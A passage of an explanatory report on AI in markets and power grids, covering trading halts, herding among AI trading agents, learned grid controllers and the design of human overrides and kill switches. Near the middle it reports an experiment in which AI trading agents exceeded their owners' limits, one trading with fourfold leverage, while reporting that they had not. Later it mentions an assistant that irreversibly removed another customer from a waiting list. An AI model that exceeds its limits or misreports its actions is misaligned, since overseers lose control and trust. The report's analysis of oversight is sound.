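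Studies of individual stocks have more cases to examine, but their results differ. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) examined minute-by-minute prices on the Taiwan stock exchange, where no stock could move more than 7% in a day. They found that prices accelerated significantly towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a collapse. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit started a short auction. An auction collects orders for a few minutes and executes them together at one price, so sellers in Spain had less reason to fear being trapped.

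Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, came closest to separating the effect of a pause from that of the price movement that caused it. They compared trading pauses in American stocks after the 2010 reforms with similar price movements that didn't lead to a pause. The pauses broke short-term price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose after trading resumed. Traders also behaved differently when they anticipated a pause.

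A trading halt is easier to defend as a way to find a credible price than as a way to calm investors. A halt helps if buyers with money are willing to return, and its design should leave sellers confident that they can trade again soon. The reopening also has to work, and reopenings often failed on 24 August 2015, when single-stock price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses.

### How much trading AI agents do

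All of this evidence comes from markets of people and mostly conventional software. Estimates of how common AI trading agents are depend on what gets counted. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) bulletin (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that machine-learning-based algorithmic trading accounts for 60–70% of equity volume in the United States and other major markets. Older estimates gave about the same share for all algorithmic trading, so the figure may include many programs that follow fixed rules. By contrast, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said in the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

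A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, supports the more cautious picture. It drew 196 responses, but the detailed findings come from 105 firms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of those firms, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. These firms do many things besides trading, so the figures don't measure AI's share of orders. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) reports that human traders think agentic trading is a long way off, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

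### The Bank of England's question about a market-wide stop

The Bank's simulations of herding among AI agents are meant to show which design features cause it. Breeden warned that the danger is greater if the agents' goals drift from the original ones, and listed three remedies the simulations could explore. The first is to make markets resilient enough to cope, and the second is to write public policy aims into the agents' objectives. The third is a set of guardrails, comparable to "circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

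Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a trigger, a duration or an authority to order the stop. Those details would determine whether the idea differs from the halts stock exchanges already have. A halt on all trading in a falling market would mostly duplicate them. A stop would be new if it applied only to AI or covered markets without an exchange-wide halt. The British government bond market has no such halt because dealers and investors trade the bonds largely by private negotiation.

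The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) gives some reason to look beyond share markets. It describes hedge funds using borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and cites market intelligence that their selling helped push up French bond yields. Those funds did not need AI to act alike, but the report also warns that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual AI agents and the dynamics among many of them, and that common technology providers are connecting firms more deeply. Business Quarter reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority.

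Officials have become more worried over time. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In the same month Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the risks of herding and manipulation by self-learning algorithms (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Evidence that these fears are justified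 has to come from other sources.

### What simulated investors did

*Project Logos* (2026), a joint simulation by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, may eventually provide evidence for setting trading halts. It will put agents based on large language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. Its aims include finding what makes the agents' decisions correlated, observing the agents under stress and exploring interventions that change their behaviour. Logos was still under way in June 2026, and BIS's description gives no results. The project studies how managers divide money among investments, which may not reveal much about selling in the seconds before a halt.

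Anand and colleagues built a simplified game in which AI investors own shares in a fund and each must choose whether to redeem its shares for cash. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do, and if the economy is strong enough, the fund survives even if they all redeem. In between, it makes sense for each investor to stay if the others stay and to redeem if the others redeem.

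Some of the investors used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and adjusts it after every trial. These investors all ended up redeeming, even when the economy was strong and redeeming made them worse off. The bulletin attributes this to the "hot stove effect", in which one bad experience discourages further attempts.

Suppose redeeming always pays an investment program £90, while staying pays £110 but has a 5% chance of paying nothing. Staying is better on average, at £104.50. If the program has learned to expect £110 from staying, and moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result, a single default will cut the estimate to £88, making redeeming look better. Unless the program sometimes experiments, it will never stay again, and its estimate will remain too low.

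Investors based on LLMs, by contrast, never redeemed when the economy was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, some redeemed and others did not, because identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, their beliefs converged and they took the same action. Q-learning investors did not respond to this information.

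Other research suggests that LLMs agree more readily when they judge a company than when they guess one another's moves. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a study in which the economist Andrew Lo and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 scenarios about a stock, varying analysts' opinions, valuation, recent price movements and volatility. The more capable the model, the less its estimate of the gap between the stock's price and its fair value changed with the inputs. If better models' judgements are steadier, investors who rely on them may hold the same stocks and sell them together.

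According to the ECB bulletin, trading halts may be needed to curb excessive withdrawals, but the experiment did not include a halt, a moving market price or a queue of orders. Its results still suggest that a halt would affect Q-learning and LLM agents differently. A Q-learning agent receives no new payoffs while trading is stopped, so it would resume with the same estimates and probably place the same orders. An LLM agent could read news during the halt, which might persuade it to hold. If the news was bad, however, agents that had disagreed could all decide to sell.

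### Triggers for agents that act alike

Even modest similarity between agents' decisions can greatly increase the pressure on a market. Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell one block of shares, with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical surplus of buying or selling is about 10 blocks. If the decisions of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.2, the typical surplus rises to about 46 blocks (√(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.2)). If all the agents decide identically, the surplus is 100 blocks.

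A price trigger can stop these agents from trading regardless of why they are selling, and it needs no information about who they are. But it takes effect only after prices have fallen, and it doesn't make the agents any less similar. It could also strengthen the magnet effect. Human traders accept different levels of risk of being locked in, so they sell at different times as a trigger approaches. Agents built on one model might all reach the 15% threshold in the earlier example at the same moment.

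Exchanges can instead use orders to decide when to halt trading. The pause in the 2010 flash crash worked partly this way. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. The Chicago exchange's safeguard calculated whether these orders would trigger one another and move the price beyond a preset distance, and paused trading before they could. An exchange could also watch for a collapse in the number of buy orders.

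Predicting a crash from order flow is harder than it looks in hindsight. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that their measure of one-sided trading, called VPIN, had signaled the flash crash in advance. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that VPIN peaked after the crash and most of its predictive power came from its link with trading volume.

A behaviour-based trigger would halt trading when many agents start doing the same thing, even before prices move much. The regulator would need to see orders from many firms at once and know which agents share a model. European rules already require firms to record which algorithm made a trading decision, but two firms may use different labels for agents built on the same LLM. The regulator also could not rely on the agents' own reports. According to ПРАЙМ's *ЦБ провел эксперимент торгов на бирже с помощью ИИ-агентов на реальных деньгах*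 (2026), a deputy governor of Russia's central bank told a conference about a small experiment the bank ran with real money. Publicly available agents exceeded their owners' limits in half of cases while reporting that they had not. One agent, told to trade only with the money in its account, traded with fourfold leverage. The article does not give the number of agents or trials, so the 50% figure is only a rough indication.

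| Trigger | Where it could act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in an index | The whole stock market | Acts late, and traders can see it coming |
| Price band | One stock | Misses slow falls and can pause many stocks separately |
| Orders that would set one another off | One exchange or contract | Misses orders that agents have not yet placed |
| Shortage of buy orders | One exchange or contract | Buyers also withdraw for harmless reasons |
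| Many agents acting alike | Several firms or markets | Needs shared data, and agents may agree because the news is bad |

The last weakness matters because selling together can be correct. If a bank has lost most of its capital, agents that sell its shares at the same time help the price reflect that loss.

Stopping only the AI agents can also worsen a shortage of buyers. Suppose investors want to sell 100 million shares in a minute and buy 80 million. If AI agents account for 70 million of the sales and 40 million of the purchases, removing them ends the shortage, leaving 30 million shares for sale and buyers for 40 million. If they account for 50 million of the sales and 60 million of the purchases, removing them leaves 50 million shares for sale and buyers for only 20 million. The shortage grows from 20 million to 30 million, so this is a false stop even if the agents look alarmingly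 alike. A regulator would have to know how much the agents were both buying and selling before using such a stop. When the fault lies in one firm's program, as it did at Knight Capital in 2012, that firm's own kill switch is a narrower remedy.

The rate of false alarms should also determine how long each kind of halt lasts. A system that checks the market once a minute makes about 98,000 checks in a trading year. If it wrongly detects a crisis in 0.1% of them, it will order about 98 false halts. At 15 minutes each, these would close the market for nearly four trading days. At five seconds each, they would close it for about eight minutes. Order-based and behaviour-based triggers are less reliable, so they are better suited to very short pauses, and longer halts should be left to large falls in price. But nobody can study the news in five seconds, so a pause that short can help only if other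 programs are ready to buy.

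## Dividing emergency power-grid decisions between relays, AI and operators

Power grids, like stock exchanges, rely on rules that people set in advance and machines carry out. A grid has several such rules, and each automatic action changes the conditions for the next one. An AI controller would have to work alongside all of these rules.

| Emergency action | Typical time | Trigger | Who can block it |
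|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | About 0.1 seconds | Current, or the ratio of voltage to current, crosses a setting | Nobody in time. Engineers choose the setting beforehand |
| Remedial scheme | Under a second to several seconds | A listed event, such as losing a particular line while flows are high | Operators can disarm it in advance |
| Automatic load shedding | Seconds | Frequency or voltage falls to a set level | Nobody in time. Many relays block themselves if the voltage is too low for a reliable frequency reading |
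| Separation into islands | Seconds, or minutes if ordered | Generators in two areas fall out of step, or an operator opens the links | Engineers can set relays to ignore brief swings |
| Load shedding by order | Minutes | An operator's judgement | The operator, or a coordinator with wider authority |

### Relays that disconnect healthy lines

A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when its readings suggest a short circuit. It has to act quickly, before the fault current destroys equipment or makes nearby generators unstable. But many relays compare voltage with current, and a healthy line carrying a heavy load at low voltage can resemble one with a distant fault. The relay may then disconnect the line needlessly. Such disconnections helped spread the 2003 blackout.

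American rules now limit how sensitive these relays can be. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. FERC's proposed rule, *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2009), called for relays that detect all faults without interfering with operators' efforts to protect the system. Its final rule, *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), approved specific criteria. The main one is that a relay must not trip a line carrying 150% or less of the load the line can sustain for about four hours.

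For the four 300 MW lines, that threshold is 450 MW. After the first failure, the other three lines carry 333 MW each, so these fast relays stay closed and operators have the ten minutes before the lines overheat. After a second failure, the last two lines carry 500 MW each, and their relays may open immediately. A controller that moves power onto a line must therefore account for the relay's setting as well as the line's rating.

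### Load shedding within three seconds

In the earlier example, a 30 GW system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 3 GW of generation, and its frequency starts to fall at 0.625 Hz per second. Suppose relays shed 1.5 GW of load at 49.0 Hz and another 1.5 GW at 48.8 Hz. Ignoring reserves and relay delay, the first stage acts after 1.6 seconds. It halves the shortage and so halves the rate of fall, to about 0.31 Hz per second. The frequency takes another 0.64 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, so the second stage acts at about 2.2 seconds and restores the balance. The frequency stays near 48.8 Hz until generators raise their output.

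Real relays and breakers take time to work. With a delay of 0.15 seconds at each stage, the frequency would settle at about 48.75 Hz. The delay matters more on a grid with little inertia. If the inertia constant is 1 second, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the grid loses only 1.5 GW of generation, the frequency falls by 1.25 Hz per second. It therefore drops another 0.25 Hz between the first relay's signal and the actual cut, which takes it past 48.8 Hz and triggers the second stage. The relays then shed 3 GW of demand to cover a loss of 1.5 GW, and the frequency rises sharply. If it rises far enough, protection systems disconnect generators, which causes another shortage.

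Load shedding can also remove too little. Suppose each 1.5 GW block of customers has rooftop solar panels producing 0.6 GW. Disconnecting the block removes the panels too, so each stage reduces the shortfall by only 0.9 GW. After both stages the system is still 1.2 GW short and the frequency is falling by 0.25 Hz per second. The European Union's network code on electricity emergency and restoration, adopted in 2017, therefore measures load shedding in "netted demand", which is consumption minus local generation. In continental Europe it requires at least six stages between 49 and 48 Hz, so more stages would follow these two if the frequency kept falling.

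Other relays shed load when voltage falls, usually to stop a local collapse. Utilities support the voltage of heavily loaded networks with shunt capacitors, which can push it too high if they stay connected after the load is shed. NERC's *Load Shedding Plans* (2010), a standard since retired, required operators to coordinate undervoltage load shedding with the tripping of these capacitors. FERC's *Order No. 818* (2015) approved newer standards for undervoltage load shedding and emergency operations.

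Load shedding does not help when the problem is a sudden loss of load. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) describes a NERC alert on "computational loads", which include data centres, that sets out seven actions companies must take. NERC had observed large customer load reductions and significant oscillations that occurred within seconds, leaving operators little or no room to respond. If data centres drawing 1.5 GW disconnected from the 30 GW system, its frequency would rise by about 0.31 Hz per second, and shedding more load would make it rise faster.

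### Remedial schemes and islands

A remedial action scheme detects a condition that engineers have studied in advance and carries out a preset response, such as disconnecting a generator, cutting load or reconfiguring the network. FERC considered a revised definition of the term in its 2015 proposal, *Revisions to Emergency Operations Reliability Standards*. On the four lines, a scheme might disconnect a 100 MW factory whenever one line opens while the total flow is 1,000 MW. That would remove the overload within about a second, without an operator having to diagnose it.

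The preset response can be wrong if something else has also failed. Suppose a scheme disconnects 1 GW of generation to relieve an overloaded line just as the 30 GW system loses another 3 GW elsewhere. The shortage becomes 4 GW, and the frequency falls to 49.0 Hz in 1.2 seconds instead of 1.6. The system is still 1 GW short after both stages of load shedding.

An AI controller could cause a similar mismatch without any equipment failing. If it reconnects lines in a new arrangement, losing one of them may no longer overload the others, but the scheme would still disconnect the factory. Engineers should bar the controller from arrangements they haven't checked against the schemes, or have it ask an operator to disarm the affected scheme first.

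Splitting the grid into islands, which run independently, stops a disturbance from spreading. The split may follow a plan, or relays may separate the network wherever generators have fallen out of step. An island survives only if its generation and load roughly match. Suppose the 30 GW system splits just after losing 3 GW of generation. The western island has 18 GW of both load and generation, and the eastern island has 12 GW of load and 9 GW of generation.

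The west is safe, but the east now has the whole shortage on a much smaller system. At the same inertia constant, its frequency falls by about 1.6 Hz per second and reaches 49.0 Hz in 0.64 seconds. The two stages of load shedding, each covering 5% of demand, remove only 1.2 GW, leaving the east 1.8 GW short. It will probably black out unless further stages act. Separation may still be the right choice if the alternative was losing both halves. An operator who delays it to save the east risks failing to protect the west.

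### The operator's duty to shed load

Load shedding by order suits slower emergencies, such as an overload that will trip a line in ten minutes. In *When manual load shedding is necessary*, Pursley, Brown and Stephens draw on experience of grid operations and call it a last resort for preventing a large cascading outage.

Operators need clear authority to use that last resort. NERC's *Reliability Responsibilities and Authorities* (2005) gave each transmission operator "clear decision-making authority" to take whatever actions its area's reliability required. A later NERC standard, *Transmission Operations*, makes action a duty, stating that the operator "shall act", by its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* contains a matching duty for reliability coordinators, who oversee wider areas. An operator who sees the overload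 coming and waits for permission from the company's managers may therefore be in breach.

Companies that receive these instructions have much less discretion. In a filing on an earlier version of the transmission standard, NERC explained that power station operators and local distribution companies must comply or report that they can't. The standard excuses them if compliance is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A distribution company can't refuse to cut 100 MW just because it expects the frequency to recover.

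An order to shed load can make a cascade worse if it cuts the wrong customers. Disconnecting a gas compressor might save 5 MW but shut down the 300 MW power station it supplies. Draft wording in NERC's *Technical Rationale for EOP-011-4* (2023) calls for load-shedding plans to minimise the use of circuits that serve such critical loads, and for manual load shedding fast enough to deal with the emergency.

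The same draft would keep manual and automatic load shedding on separate circuits as far as possible. Suppose operators have already cut 0.75 GW by hand from the customers assigned to the 49.0 Hz stage. If the system then loses 3 GW, that stage can remove only another 0.75 GW. The second stage removes 1.5 GW, leaving the system 0.75 GW short. An AI that recommends which customers to cut should therefore have access to the list of circuits reserved for the relays.

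The EU code also lets transmission operators shed load manually. They can disconnect demand directly or through distribution companies to stop an emergency from spreading or getting worse, including when lines are overloaded or voltage is too low. Once a transmission operator tells a distribution company how much demand to disconnect, the company must do so without undue delay.

### How a learned controller switches the network

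Most research on learned grid control concerns topology, or how equipment is connected. Inside a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal conductors called busbars. Moving some of them to a second busbar changes the routes power can take. Suppose three lines, each rated at 300 MW, carry 400, 300 and 200 MW. A suitable busbar change might bring them all to 300 MW without cutting off any customers. Such a change can't help the three lines in the main example, because they have to carry 1,000 MW with a combined rating of 900 MW.

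The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones lead to higher rewards. van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, review work based on Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by RTE, the French transmission operator. The problem has three parts:

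- **State.** The controller receives the network's connections, the flow on each line, and the current generation and demand.
- **Action.** It can rearrange a substation, connect or disconnect a line, change generators' output, or use storage where there is any.
- **Reward.** It scores points at each step, for instance for keeping spare capacity on the lines.

Nearly all of these controllers act only when the most heavily loaded line passes a hazard threshold, so they do nothing most of the time. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) set this threshold at 95% of the line's limit, which improved learning because the controller could ignore calm periods.

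However, a threshold based on present loading can miss a grid that is one failure away from overload. Before the first trip, each of the four lines carried 250 MW, or 83% of its rating, so Subramanian and colleagues' controller would have stayed idle. But the corridor could safely lose a line only if each carried no more than 225 MW. A better threshold for real operation would use the highest loading expected after the worst single failure, which here is 111% of a line's rating.

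Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, add a second learned model, which predicts how heavily loaded the busiest line will be one step after each possible action. On their largest grid the controller keeps the 512 least risky of 73,357 possible actions and then combines two scores:

total score = learned preference − weight × predicted loading

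Suppose the controller's learned preference is 2 for one action and 1 for another, but the predicted loadings are 110% and 90%. Subtracting 10 times each loading gives totals of 2 − 11 = −9 and 1 − 9 = −8. Converting these totals to probabilities gives the second action a 73% chance of being chosen. The prediction covers only one step, so the controller can still choose an action that relieves a line now but causes an overload an hour later.

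### Test results

All the results below come from simulations lasting up to a week, which Dogoulis and Cordy counted as 2,017 five-minute steps.

| Test | Grid | Learned controller | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | 14 substations | Found a way through 965 of 1,000 scenarios | Doing nothing succeeded in 297 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 14 substations | Lasted 2,017 steps | Exhaustive search also lasted 2,017 |
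| Dogoulis and Cordy | 36 substations, with maintenance | Lasted 1,774 steps | Ordinary reinforcement learning lasted 1,391 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118 substations, with attacks on lines | Lasted 435 steps | A specialised competition controller lasted 718, and ordinary reinforcement learning 113 |

Subramanian and colleagues reached the figure of 965 by running each scenario between 14 and 40 times and counting it as a success if any attempt worked. That is a fair test for a tool that makes suggestions to a person who can check them, but it overstates how well the tool would perform as the sole controller, because it would get only one attempt.

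Dogoulis and Cordy's hardest test is the closest to a cascade, because a simulated opponent could disconnect up to three lines at a time. Their controller kept the grid running for about 36 hours on average, compared with about 60 for the specialised controller. Part of the gap is because their controller could make only one change at a time, while the rules allowed several. Each test used only five unseen weeks.

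Simpler methods are often good enough. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the second- and third-placed entries in the 2022 competition used no learning. They searched a reduced list of actions for ones that would relieve the lines. The second-placed team had also tried reinforcement learning, but it didn't improve their results. On Dogoulis and Cordy's 36-substation grid, an exhaustive search beat the learned controller. The search took an average of 184 milliseconds per step and the learned controller about 1 millisecond, but that difference doesn't matter when a line has ten minutes left.

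A learned controller becomes more useful when the remedy needs several changes at once. That grid has 66,978 single actions but about 2.2 billion pairs, and testing every pair at the same speed would take more than an hour and a half. The controller could narrow the list to a few hundred candidates, which an ordinary simulator could then check in time.

### Unfamiliar failures and overlooked remedies

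A controller trained on normal operation is weakest in a cascade because it has seen few examples of one. Having it act only when grid stress passes a threshold helps, because its training then concentrates on stressed grids. But an intact network with one overloaded line is still very different from a network that has lost several lines and split in two.

A good score in the simulator is evidence that a controller can manage overloads, but it is almost no help in judging whether the controller could handle a fall in frequency. In the competitions that van der Sar and colleagues describe, a run ends as soon as any customer or generator is cut off. The controller is therefore never trained on a grid that has already shed load, as the 30 GW system has after 1.6 seconds. The simulator also advances in five-minute steps and balances generation and demand by itself.

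A switching action that would relieve congestion under the planned conditions can make it worse if the wind changes even modestly. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) planned switching actions for a simulated grid, then tested them under four changes in wind output. In two cases they raised or lowered all wind output by 10%, and in the other two they raised it by 25% on one side of the grid and cut it by 25% on the other. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing, with potentially disastrous overloads. An average improvement would hide those failures, which are the ones most likely to start a cascade.

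The case for using these controllers anyway is that they search options people rarely consider. Subramanian and colleagues' grid has only 14 substations but more than 23 million possible arrangements. They argue that a controller may suggest actions operators don't know or aren't used to. Fuxjäger and colleagues report that combining learned switching with changes to generators' output kept a simulated grid running in 82% of cases, compared with 75% for changing output alone, and cut the cost of those changes by 60%. They expect smaller savings on a real grid.

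This is reasonable evidence that switching offers useful remedies, but it doesn't directly compare the controller with people. The 75% figure comes from a program that wasn't allowed to switch the network, although an experienced operator would have been allowed to. A fairer trial would give operators the same scenarios with and without the controller's suggestions, and count both the extra remedies they found and the bad suggestions they accepted.

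Both findings support using a learned controller early. While the network is intact and an overloaded line has tens of minutes before it trips, the controller can propose unusual remedies and a simulator can test them. The controller's authority should narrow once relays have shed load or the grid has split, because its test results no longer apply.

### Learned load shedding and language-model assistants

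A learned controller could decide how much load to cut. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists one such project, HADREC, which applies deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. Such a controller might measure frequency, voltage and their rates of change, and would choose which blocks of customers to disconnect. Its training would penalise both unsafe conditions and unnecessary cuts.

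A learned controller could shed load sooner than fixed relay stages. On the 30 GW system, a fall of 0.625 Hz per second implies a 3 GW shortage if the inertia constant is 4 seconds. The controller could shed 3 GW after half a second and stop the fall at about 49.7 Hz. But if the inertia constant is 2 seconds, the shortage is only 1.5 GW, and the controller would cut twice as much as necessary. It might also disconnect customers when reserves were about to make that unnecessary. Fixed stages are slower, but they act only after the frequency has fallen far enough to indicate a serious shortage. It would be safer for a learned controller to set the size and location of each stage every hour and for the relays to control the timing.

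Language-model assistants work on a slower timescale. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has proposed one, eGridGPT, for control rooms. *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2025) describes agents that act as a "co-pilot" for engineers, running standard grid simulators under human guidance. During an overload, an assistant could find the relevant procedure or set up a simulation, which might save several minutes. There is far less measured evidence on how well such assistants perform than on how well learned switching does.

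### What current guidance allows

American guidance treats AI as support for operators. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026) is a presentation for Texas RE, the regional body that monitors compliance with NERC's standards in most of Texas. It describes AI as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators, and says humans should review AI recommendations and fit AI into the existing NERC framework.

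One of Dziho's demonstrations shows why the review matters. He trained a model to label points on a small network as normal or at risk of abnormal voltage. It labeled 84% of the points correctly but missed 5 of the 21 at risk and raised false alarms on 2 of the 24 normal ones. The data covered a single moment and included no equipment failures, so the model would probably do worse in a cascade.

T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, an Electric Power Research Institute project whose founding members include NERC. The project will produce more detailed guidance in the form of a framework covering failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and a toolkit for judging whether an AI system is ready for use. Assessing a system under this framework would not change a utility's legal duties.

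Those duties limit what an AI could do alone. NERC defines an Operating Instruction as a command by "operating personnel", and excludes discussion of possible options. Under that wording, a power station doesn't have to obey an AI's recommendation until a person issues it as an instruction. Transmission operators might be freer to let an AI switch their own equipment, since the standard also refers to the operator's "own actions", but they would still be answerable for the result.

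## Building an override that works under stress

An operator who is responsible for an AI's switching needs a way to overrule it while lines are heating and alarms are sounding. A law may require a stop button, but engineers still have to decide what the button stops and what happens after an operator presses it.

### What the override stops and how long it holds

| Scope | In the four-line case | Drawback |
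|---|---|---|
| One action | Block the order to cut off the hospital's district | The AI may repeat the order or do the same harm another way |
| One function | Remove the AI's power to shed load | Somebody else must shed load if it becomes necessary |
| One site | Disconnect the AI from the city's power station | The AI's other decisions may assume it still controls the station |
| Whole fleet | Stop every copy of the controller | Every site needs its fallback at once |

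A narrow override preserves whatever the AI is doing well, but operators can use one only if engineers separated the functions beforehand. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not tell American users from others, so it had to disable access for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. A company can avoid a similar problem internally by giving each AI agent its own account. Staff can then see which agent misbehaved and switch off only that one, as Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*.

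A human command should also stay in force until a person releases it. Suppose the operator blocks the order to cut off the hospital's district, but the AI still needs to cut 100 MW of load. If the block applies only once, the AI may send the same order five seconds later, and the operator would have to keep cancelling it instead of dealing with the overload.

People can also give conflicting commands. On Airbus airliners, the flight computers add the two pilots' sidestick movements unless one pilot presses a priority button, so a pilot pushing the nose down can cancel a colleague's attempt to pull it up. A grid control system should accept commands for each piece of equipment from only one desk at a time and show everyone which desk that is.

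### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an override, but it was hard to use in time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, together killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS, a non-AI program that relied on that one sensor, responded by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

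The pilots could move the stabiliser back with thumb switches, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches, moving the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees further out of position after three rounds. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections didn't fully offset its movements.

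To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to recognise the fault and flip two cutout switches. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The airline crews also faced a stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings, and before the first crash their manuals did not explain MCAS.

The Ethiopian crew did flip the switches, but this also disconnected the motor that the thumb switches used. At such high speed, the force on the tail made the backup hand wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic commands and left the thumb switches working. Boeing's change made the override too broad, because using it to stop the fault also removed the pilots' best means of recovery.

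The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the cutout switches at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and landed safely. That flight does not prove that the override would work for a normal crew, because airlines do not normally carry a third pilot to help with the diagnosis.

Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. All three changes restrict the automation and do not depend on pilots reacting faster.

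### What happens after the stop

When an operator disconnects an AI, the equipment can hold its last setting, move to a preset one or follow a fallback controller. Suppose batteries in the city are supplying 100 MW and have 50 MWh left. If they hold their output, the operator has 30 minutes to replace that power. If the preset is zero and they move to it, the three surviving lines immediately return to carrying 333 MW each.

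A freeze, which blocks new commands but leaves existing settings alone, is often a useful first step. If the operator is wrong to use it, a freeze does little harm as long as conditions are changing slowly. But if demand is rising by 20 MW a minute, the overload grows by 100 MW during a five-minute freeze.

Some actions are much harder to undo than others. Operators can reconnect a district in minutes, but a large steam power station may take hours to restart, and a completed trade usually stands. Information Security Buzz reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised companies using AI agents to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes and could not reverse it. An AI that can shed load on its own should therefore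 need separate permission to shut down a power station.

### Knight Capital

Undoing a change can also make things worse, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered on 1 August 2012. It had installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server activated a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. That function kept sending orders because it no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order. In 45 minutes Knight sent four million unintended orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013).

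No automatic limit stopped the orders. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* says that emails sent before the market opened could have revealed the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody reviewed them in time. The firm's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the system that sent orders, and the orders continued while staff looked for the cause.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. If Knight had blocked all orders before attempting the repair, the wrong diagnosis would have done no further damage.

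Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it bought and those it sold short, and lost $460 million. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but it didn't block anything. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders in about a second.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advises brokers to have controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally. Halting is easier for a broker than for a grid. A needless halt would have sent Knight's customers to other brokers for a while, but a grid controller that stops during an overload can leave nobody to reduce the load on the lines.

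### Getting the command through

Logging in takes time that the operator may not have. In the earlier illustrative distribution, 58% of crews order load shedding by minute nine. If they first need a minute to enter a password and a code, the share falls to 50%. It is better for operators to identify themselves at the start of a shift and then use a guarded switch in the locked control room.

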